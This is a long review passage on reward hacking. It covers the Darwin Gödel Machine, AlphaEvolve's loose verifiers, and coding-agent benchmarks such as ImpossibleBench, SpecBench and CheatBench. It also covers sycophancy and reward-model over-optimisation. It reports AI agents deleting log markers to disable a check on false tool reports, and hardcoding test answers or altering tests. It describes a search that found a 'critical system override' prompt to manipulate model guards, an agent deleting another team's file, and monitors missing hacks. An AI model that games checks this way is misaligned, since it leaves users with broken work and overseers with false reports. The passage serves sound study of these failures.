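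*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* estimates how often such searches fail to produce real gains. The agents could see one set of evaluations, and the researchers withheld another that was closer to real use. In 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the runs on algorithm-design tasks, the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. The share rose with the number of optimisation steps, from 26.4% after 10 to 57.8% after 100. These figures probably overstate the number of loopholes, because they include kernels that are correct but tuned too closely to the visible tests. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced the KernelBench figure by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but had no consistent effect on the other tasks.

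### A missing marker in the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software. An agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then scores the modified agent on programming tasks and stores it in an archive if it can still edit code. Any agent in the archive can become the next parent, but those with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be chosen. Over 80 rounds, the best score on one benchmark of software repairs rose from 20% to 50%.

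In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce how often agents falsely reported using a tool, for instance to run tests. The check relied on special markers in the agents' logs to detect these false reports. Agent 114 in the archive got a high score by removing the markers, so the check could no longer detect false reports. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without such a trick.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, but the markers were in code that the agents could edit, so an agent could disable the check without seeing it. A safer design would have a program outside the agent record each use of a tool. The log of failures that the agent learns from could still be misleading, but the agent could not erase that record.

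### AlphaEvolve and loose verifiers

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies this kind of search to mathematics. A language model writes programs that search for a mathematical object, such as a dense arrangement of spheres, and a verifier scores the best object each program finds. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

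Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited faults in the verifier. It happened on the first problem they tried. The aim was to find a non-negative function $f$ with the highest possible value of

$$M(f) = \frac{\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}.$$

The verifier estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with highly irregular ones that exploited the estimate and got impossibly high scores.

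Estimating an area from sampled points can give the wrong answer. For example, the function $\sin^2(100\pi x)$ is zero at every multiple of 0.01, so a verifier that samples it only at those points will calculate an area of 0 between 0 and 1, when the real area is 0.5. The area is in the denominator of the formula above, so underestimating it raises the score. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411, which made the error obvious. On a problem without a proven limit, a small false improvement could have been mistaken for a discovery.

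Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width $h$. The area is then exactly $h$ times the sum of the heights. The integral in the numerator changes linearly as $t$ moves from one multiple of $h$ to the next, so if 1 is also a multiple of $h$, the minimum must lie at a multiple of $h$. A verifier that checks only those points therefore computes the score exactly, though the best step function may score below the best function of any kind.

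Other problems require a function to stay positive everywhere, and a verifier that checks only certain points can miss a dip between them. Take

$$p(x) = (x - 0.005)^2 - 0.000001.$$

The function $p(x) = (x - 0.005)^2 - 0.000001$ is positive at every multiple of 0.01 but negative between 0.004 and 0.006, so a check of only those multiples would wrongly accept it as positive. Interval arithmetic avoids this mistake by calculating with whole ranges. If $x$ lies between 0 and 0.01, then $x - 0.005$ lies between −0.005 and 0.005, its square lies between 0 and 0.000025, and $p(x)$ lies between −0.000001 and 0.000024. Since the lower limit is negative, the verifier does not certify the function. *Entropy bounds and global couplings for union-closed families* (2026) uses this method to prove inequalities over entire ranges, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The method can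 reject a function that is positive throughout the range, but it never accepts one that is negative anywhere in it.

Exact checks are slow, so researchers often search with a faster, less exact check and confirm the best result afterwards. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast, "leaky" verifier that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) converts the final solution to fractions and checks every constraint again. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023) scores evolved programs on a subset of inputs, then proves limits on the error of the most important programs across all inputs. The final check prevents a false claim, but the search may already have wasted time on a loophole in the fast check.

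*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) also uses AlphaEvolve to speed up the verifier itself, in some cases by a factor of 10,000. A fault in the evolved verifier could let an invalid result pass, so the final result should also pass the original, slower verifier.

### When a language model does the checking

Georgiev and colleagues used cheap language models as part of the test in two experiments. In one, the evolved program had to identify a hidden function and could put simple questions to a model that had been given the function. The model had instructions never to reveal it, but certain phrasings led it to include the formula in its answer, and the best programs became those that extracted the formula fastest. Georgiev and colleagues then accepted only "yes" or "no" from the model and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped programs from extracting the formula,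 but the model's answers were often wrong.

The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards, who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules, and three doors hiding \$0, \$100 and \$110. A program could ask two yes/no questions before choosing a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Within minutes the search found questions that guarantee \$110 if the guards follow their rules. This solution scored only \$83 because the language models playing the guards did not reliably give the answers the rules required.

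The search next tried clearer wording, then manipulation. The winning program used a message that declared a "critical system override" and instructed the guard to tell the truth, which earned \$110 every time. In this reversal, the metric ranked a trick above a correct solution the search had already found. Ordinary code could play the guards without mistakes, but only if the questions were in a formal language.

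Even an exact verifier checks only the cases it is given. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method of placing as few rectangular tiles as possible on an $n \times n$ grid, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. They asked for a method that works for every $n$ but scored it only on values of $n$ that are perfect squares. The evolved program was optimal for those values and inconsistent for others. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another study that used AlphaEvolve, therefore interprets results in relation to the test set and penalties used. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes the mathematician responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended problem and proving that a pattern continues beyond the tested cases.

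### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean removes the dependence on test cases. The user writes a statement in a formal language, and the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) contrasts the two kinds of search. One looks for the program with the highest score, while the other looks for any proof $\pi$ of a statement $T$ such that

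$$\text{Verifier}(\pi, T) = 1.$$

If $T$ is exactly what the user wanted to know and the checker works correctly, an accepted proof settles the question, however strange the proof looks. No amount of optimisation will then produce a false result.

One of the problems Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, where the points have coordinates in a finite number system. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions. Two other AI systems then handled the proof of its size: Deep Think wrote it, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean so that a computer could check it. In four dimensions the proof used more advanced mathematics and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

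A proof can still be of the wrong statement. Suppose GenProg's users had asked for a proof that the sorting program's output is always in order. The program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean would accept the proof. The users needed a proof that, for every list $\ell$, the output $f(\ell)$ is in order and is a rearrangement of $\ell$.

Even the full statement doesn't require speed, which most users want. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds the sorted one satisfies the statement, but 20 numbers have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ arrangements, so at a billion a second the program could take 77 years. A user who cares about speed has to include it in the statement or measure it separately, and measuring it brings back the problems with timers.

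A proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so a search that uses only its verdict can't tell which failed attempts are more promising (the bootstrap problem). Researchers can add a heuristic score to rank them. A loophole in that score may waste the search's time, but it can't make a false proof pass as long as every proof must still pass the checker. A bug in the checker, or an extra assumption slipped into the proof, could still let a false result through.

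Proving that a construction works does not show that it is the best one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The best proven upper limit at the time was 868, which came from a separate proof and not from checking the arrangement. The arrangement was therefore at most 275 spheres short of the maximum.

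## Coding agents graded by tests

Few programs have a formal statement of everything they should do, so developers mostly rely on tests. GenProg used tests to choose between variants of one program. AI companies also use tests to train the language models behind coding agents. A loophole in the tests can do more damage during training, because the model may learn a habit from it and repeat it in other tasks.

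### Passing tests as a reward

In outline, the training repeats four steps:

1. The developer gives the model a task, such as a bug to fix, and tools for editing files and running programs.
2. The model makes many separate attempts.
3. Scoring software runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward, for example 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the rewarded attempts.

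The intended value is how well the software does what the user wants on every input it will meet, while the metric covers only the tested inputs. With a reward of 0 or 1, the expected reward is the probability of passing, which has two parts:

$$J = P(\text{passes and works}) + P(\text{passes but doesn't work}).$$

Training raises the sum, and the reward doesn't favour one part over the other.

How quickly a loophole spreads depends on how hard the honest solution is. In a simplified version of the training, the developer keeps the attempts that pass and trains the model to imitate them. Suppose that the model uses a loophole in a fraction $q$ of its attempts, that the loophole always passes, and that honest attempts pass with probability $h$. After one round, the new fraction $q'$ satisfies

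$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{1}{h}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If $q$ starts at 1% and honest attempts pass 10% of the time, $q$ rises to 9%, 50% and 91% over three rounds. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time, $q$ is still only about 1.4% after three rounds. (Real training also makes the honest attempts better, which slows the spread.)

According to the US standards agency NIST, developers ran into this problem as they began using reinforcement learning for software tasks, and evaluators of finished models now also have to look for loopholes in their own tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. The same models disavowed such strategies when asked, so misunderstanding the request doesn't explain their behaviour.

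An agent can pass tests by writing a program that recognises them and treats them as special cases, or by altering the tests or the code that scores them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a nonprofit research institute, reports both. Software can also pass without any trick if the tests check one feature at a time and the features work alone but fail when a user combines them.

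### Features that work alone but not together

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents build 30 systems from written specifications. The reference versions range from a reader for a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests, most of which check a single feature. A hidden set combines those features in ways the specification already requires, and the reference versions pass both sets. The benchmark scores each program by the difference between its two pass rates,

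$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

All the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. In one database task, agents wrote separate pieces of code to join tables, group rows and filter the groups. Their programs passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had added.

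The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. One agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct outputs for the visible test programs, then stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up the answers in this table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the search had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because it had the higher visible score. This is a reversal, with a gap of at least 43 points if hidden tests stand in for the intended value.

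The difference $\Delta$ was 97 points for the table, but $\Delta$ only compares two scores of one program, so a program that fails every test gets a perfect $\Delta$ of zero. It also doesn't distinguish deliberate exploits from unfinished work. When Zhao and colleagues inspected programs by hand, they found that deliberate exploits were rare, while isolated features and missed edge cases were much more common. They count all of these as reward hacking. A user with a broken database may not care about the cause, but the figures are not rates of cheating.

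Larger systems had larger differences. The 90th percentile of $\Delta$ rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size alone was a poor predictor ($R^2 = 0.21$). Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact, which grows much faster than the number of features.

Adding combined tests to the visible set cut $\Delta$ from 35 points to 9 for the database, but $\Delta$ rose by 25 points for the compiler. The database has only 11 hidden tests, each worth 9 points, so its improvement amounts to about three tests.

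Human supervision doesn't remove the problem if the supervisors rely on incomplete tests. With people guiding it throughout, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler that passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the missing points came from invalid programs that it accepted but should have rejected. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler could reject invalid ones.

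### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Researchers can separate tricks from unfinished work by making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses a language model to change the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the specification. If the original test expected $f(2) = 4$, the new one might expect 5. A second version includes both tests, which no ordinary function can satisfy together. The agent has instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, and nobody has to judge the agent's behaviour.

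The cheating rate depended heavily on the kind of task. With one test changed, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of short programming puzzles but on 76% of repairs to real software projects. Claude models mostly altered the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, some of which left the test files untouched.

The wording of the prompt could matter even more. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. But the loosest prompt asked the agent to implement the specification *and* pass all the tests. These instructions conflicted, so an agent that wrote a special case to pass the tests was arguably following half of the request.

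Zhong and colleagues also tried changing what the agents could do:

- Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.
- Making the tests read-only stopped agents from altering them but did not prevent special-casing.
- Letting an agent end the task by asking for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% on the contradictory repairs, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

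The last result suggests that some of the cheating came from a set-up that kept returning failed attempts for another try. An employee with no way to report a faulty test might also look for ways around it.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. This is a more common situation than an impossible task, where the agent has no honest route. In one task, the agent has to search a 50 MB log for certain records, but a nearby folder meant for the scoring software contains the answer. In another, it has to train and evaluate a small statistical model, but the submission check only looks for plausible figures and a file with the right name. Thaman used fixed rules to search a record of the agent's commands for six kinds of exploit. Checking 50 flagged runs by hand turned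 up three false alarms, and another 50 runs without flags contained no missed exploits, though the rules could still miss new kinds.

The comparison most relevant to training is between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The difference was similar in all four families of task.

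This is strong evidence that the later training matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to a high rate either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained with it as part of a broader programme, and both had rates of zero on the standard tasks.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They used eight settings, five of them outside coding. In one, a customer service agent can withhold the link to a satisfaction survey from angry customers. In another, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it. A sales agent can reach its quota by recording invalid sales.

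The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% of its earlier value. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training used coding and mathematics problems, so the models may have picked up habits that carried over most strongly to similar tasks. Part of the rise could also reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them.

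Models took shortcuts more often on Thaman's harder tasks. This fits the arithmetic of imitation above, in which a loophole gains most when honest attempts usually fail. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but the same shortcuts. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. R1-Zero's shortcut rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from zero to 1.8%. Claude's increase is too small to be convincing by itself, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

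Thaman cut exploits from 6.5% of runs to 0.8% by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring code and checking each step. The success rate barely changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. These measures are patches, like Sims's settling period, and Thaman expects diminishing returns from them as models find subtler exploits.

### Newer agents and planted answers

By September 2026, a model's cheating rate on coding tasks could be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents in ten categories, including mathematics, protein design, board games and software engineering. Most tasks contain a clue that leads to an answer the agent isn't supposed to use. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to use the answer does. In software engineering, for example, the agent cheats if it looks for an existing fix in the project's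 history. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%.

In December, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the company's own reward-hacking test. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. The lowest published rates include 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

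Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes an agent in the test that was asked to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives further scores of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

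The table compares the two tests. In the last three rows, Gray Swan's figure is for a newer version of the model.

| Model | CheatBench, all ten categories | CheatBench, software engineering | Gray Swan's tracker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (tracker: 5.2) | 46% | 10% | 4.1% |
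| GPT-6 Astra (tracker: 6.2) | 47% | 0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol (tracker: 6.2) | 72% | 0% | 1.1% |

GPT-6 Sol would rank among the most honest models if it were tested only on software engineering, but it cheated on most of the other tasks. Averages can also mislead, because they can hide frequent cheating in one category. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 62% of the time in mathematics, which accounts for more than half of its score. Without mathematics, its average would be 5.6%. On the tracker, an agent that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2.

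### Why the rates differ

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of ImpossibleBench's changed software-repair tasks and on none of CheatBench's software tasks. The benchmarks define cheating differently. ImpossibleBench counts any pass on a test that contradicts the specification, while CheatBench counts attempts to find the reference fix. A model could easily do one and not the other, so the figures don't contradict each other.

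What counts as cheating is also open to dispute. Phan and colleagues object that an agent given inconsistent tests can repair them and openly say so, which many users would welcome. ImpossibleBench counts this as cheating, with some justification, since its instructions forbid changing the tests. In one of the settings outside coding, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tell the model that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. A model that picks that answer might be gaming the grader or doing what it thinks the user wants.

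Different definitions probably also explain why the benchmarks give conflicting results for capable models. Zhao and colleagues found smaller differences $\Delta$ for stronger models, partly because stronger models are better at making features work together. Zhong and colleagues used tasks where extra ability could only help a model get round the tests, and found that more capable models generally cheated more.

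The measured rate of cheating also depends on the judge. ImpossibleBench needs no judge, and Thaman applies the same fixed rules to every run, but many of CheatBench's tasks rely on a language model to review what the agent did. Zhong and colleagues found that language models used as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger software repairs. At the lower detection rates, an agent that cheated in 20% of its runs would appear to cheat in 8–13%. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes and using software to detect automatically when an agent exploits them.

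Judges often read the reasoning a model writes while working. In Thaman's tests, 72% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, often a remark about saving time. A judge reading the reasoning would have found no explicit rationale for the other 28%.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a risk of also using monitors during training. If developers subtract reward whenever a monitor detects a hack, training favours the hacks that the monitor misses, because those keep their full reward. They instead confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments, removing these parameters could also prevent hacks that the monitor had missed, though they tested only small models and simple monitors.

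Agents also cheat more on some tasks than on others. In Thaman's study, cheating rates jumped at the fifth step in a chain of tasks, the first step whose result the agent could not check. The harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools, can have a larger effect than the choice of model. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's harness to a general one, its average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. In a chess task, replacing one sentence of the prompt made cheating fall sharply. The original sentence had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which they may have taken as permission to use one.

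### Is the problem receding?

The tracker's low scores have encouraged some optimism. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports them under the line "The end of reward hacking?" There is a reasonable case that the newest models have improved. Gray Swan's scenarios are private, so developers can't train on them directly. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% on the same test where Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, though another new Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 18.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 did well on both the tracker and CheatBench, which different organisations designed.

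Phan and colleagues checked whether models behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. Agents that said they suspected a test cheated no less often than the others. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only suspicions that the agents wrote down.

Comparing scores from different benchmarks makes the improvement look larger than it is. Claude Fable's score fell from 46% in September to 4.1% in December, but both the model and the test had changed. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 11.2% to 4.1%, although the model was the same both times. The new test was apparently easier for it, so the change of test probably also explains some of the fall in Claude Fable's score.

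The more basic difficulty is that a benchmark of known loopholes is itself a heuristic metric. It is meant to measure how rarely an agent games any task a user might give it, but it covers only the opportunities that someone thought to plant. Suppose an agent takes 20% of its opportunities to cheat, and half the opportunities it meets in real work are of kinds that benchmarks cover. If training cuts its rate on those kinds to 1% and leaves the others unchanged, the benchmark will show a twentyfold improvement, but the real rate will have fallen only from 20% to 10.5%.

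Private scenarios prevent an agent from memorising the test, but model developers and benchmark designers still read about the same exploits. Phan and colleagues accept this limitation, writing that a low score on CheatBench shows only that an agent "did not take the opportunities we planted". Efroni's benchmark addresses the problem more directly by testing whether a warning in the prompt also prevents exploits that the warning doesn't mention.

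Benchmarks of cheating also leave out most of what Zhao and colleagues found. An agent that builds a database whose features fail when used together hasn't tampered with anything or crossed a boundary, so a benchmark could find no cheating even though the software doesn't work. Hidden tests of the finished product come closer to measuring what the user wants, and a company can write some for its own projects without deciding what counts as cheating.

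User reports are another possible check, but so far they can't show whether the rate of reward hacking is changing. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents from public posts, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified them, and nobody knows how many sessions led to no complaint. Users may also not notice most failures of this kind, and so not report them.

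## Answers scored by formulas and reward models

Computers can run tests on software but usually not on a legal argument or a summary, so developers score these with a formula or with a second model trained to predict what people prefer. As developers optimise harder for the score, the answers may improve for a while and then get worse. Designers would like to predict when this will happen.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, describe a case with no visible useful phase. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes/no legal question, and rewarded it for sounding like a lawyer:

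$$M = \tilde c + 0.7\,\tilde l + 0.3\,\tilde w.$$

Here $\tilde c$, $\tilde l$ and $\tilde w$ are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words, each measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at 3. During training the metric rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The "true reward", which is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed near zero.

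| On 320 test questions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The true reward stays roughly flat and shows little of the damage, because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both score about zero. The figures in the table give an average of $0.9 \times (0.556 - 0.444) \approx 0.10$ before training and $0.109 \times (0.657 - 0.343) \approx 0.03$ afterwards.

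Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal response to this kind of formula. They assume that a model can write equally long and scholarly text with or without a final "Answer: Yes". Since the score doesn't depend on the answer, leaving it out doesn't lower the score. Abstaining is only one of the best policies, because a long essay that ends with an answer scores just as well.

The length limit probably broke the tie. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the formula rewarded longer answers up to about 308 words. By the second half of training, answers averaged 250 tokens, and the instructions put the yes or no at the end, where the limit could cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of space, but running the trained model with a higher limit would show which.

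The suggested fixes are to ask for the answer first and to reward length only up to what fits. A bonus for correct answers would also help, but it would have to be more than about 2 points for a short correct answer to outscore the essays, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 and the essays late in training averaged about 1.0.

### Learned reward models

Most chatbot developers use a learned reward model instead of a handwritten formula. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then trains a neural network to give each answer a score $r$. The probability that people prefer one answer to the other is predicted from the two scores, with the same formula that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method for repairing rewards applies to total rewards. An answer has a 0.5 probability of being preferred when the scores are equal and 0.88 when it is two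 points ahead. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, so the preferred answer tends to score higher.

The developer can then use the reward model to score millions of new answers without asking people to judge them. Training a language model on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A reward model can fit its training data well and still be a poor target for optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the optimised model writes different answers from those that people compared, so the reward model's accuracy on the old answers guarantees little about the new ones. People also disagree about which answers are better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people comparing summaries agreed with one another only about 67% of the time, and the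 reward model agreed with them nearly as often.

Changing the mix of rewards can make a deployed model behave worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please, to the point of validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the influence of the primary one.

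### Measuring the distance from the starting model

To limit such failures, developers usually penalise the model for moving away from where it started. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the new and starting models give answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If one answer rises from 1% to 50% and the others shrink in proportion, the divergence is

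$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.6\ \text{nats}.$$

Published divergence figures aren't always comparable. In the legal experiment, accuracy on a set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the logged divergence reached only 0.007 nats. That figure is probably an average per token, because a divergence of 0.007 nats over whole answers can change the probability of any outcome by at most six percentage points.

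### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how real quality changes with this distance. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised against them, and scored the results with the gold model. The small model's score is the metric $M$, and the gold score stands in for the intended value $V$.

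They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The divergence is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the average gold score relative to the starting model followed

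$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the early gains, and $b$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. The curves peak where their derivatives are zero, which gives $a - 2bd = 0$ and $a - b\log d - b = 0$.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
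| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Distance at which all gains are gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

The baseline loss is positive beyond the distance in the last row. Best-of-$n$ reaches that distance at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. In practice, best-of-$n$ can need too many answers to get that far. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, it peaks at about 1,400 answers but would need about 200 billion to lose all its gains.

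Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then found that it predicted the gold score well up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, and more training data also helped, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement over chance. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states instead that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that their result on the penalty may depend on the training settings.

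One of Gao and colleagues' prompts asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest metric score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the metric and 0.48 on the gold model. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, with a higher metric score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore gave the pothole answer a higher score than the sponge, though few people would prefer it. They acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this kind of error, where the labels differ from what people want.

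Fresh labels should move the peak. Gao and colleagues consider splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and training a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the reinforcement-learning score becomes

$$d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k),$$

which puts the peak $k$ times as far away and makes it $k$ times as high. Four rounds would then quadruple the best attainable score. This is surely too optimistic for large $k$, since later rounds have less left to improve, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down at short distances.

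### Why the curve doesn't warn the designer

Predicting the peak from the curve requires knowing $a$ and $b$, and fitting them requires gold scores at several distances. A designer without a gold model sees only the metric, which keeps rising past the peak.

Small errors in the coefficients also shift the predicted peak, especially for reinforcement learning. If $a/b$ is estimated at 3, the predicted peak is at $e^4 \approx 55$ nats. If the true $b$ is 10% lower, the peak is at about 106 nats. For best-of-$n$, the same error moves the peak by only 23%.

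People can replace the gold model if the designer can get enough of their time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people compared summaries from models trained to different distances. The summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The 2025 textbook describes a check that takes less of people's time, which is to split the preference data in half, train a reward model on each half and optimise against only one of them. When the score from the other reward model stops rising, the model being trained is probably exploiting errors in the one it is optimised against. This check misses errors that both reward models share, such as favouring long answers because the labellers did.

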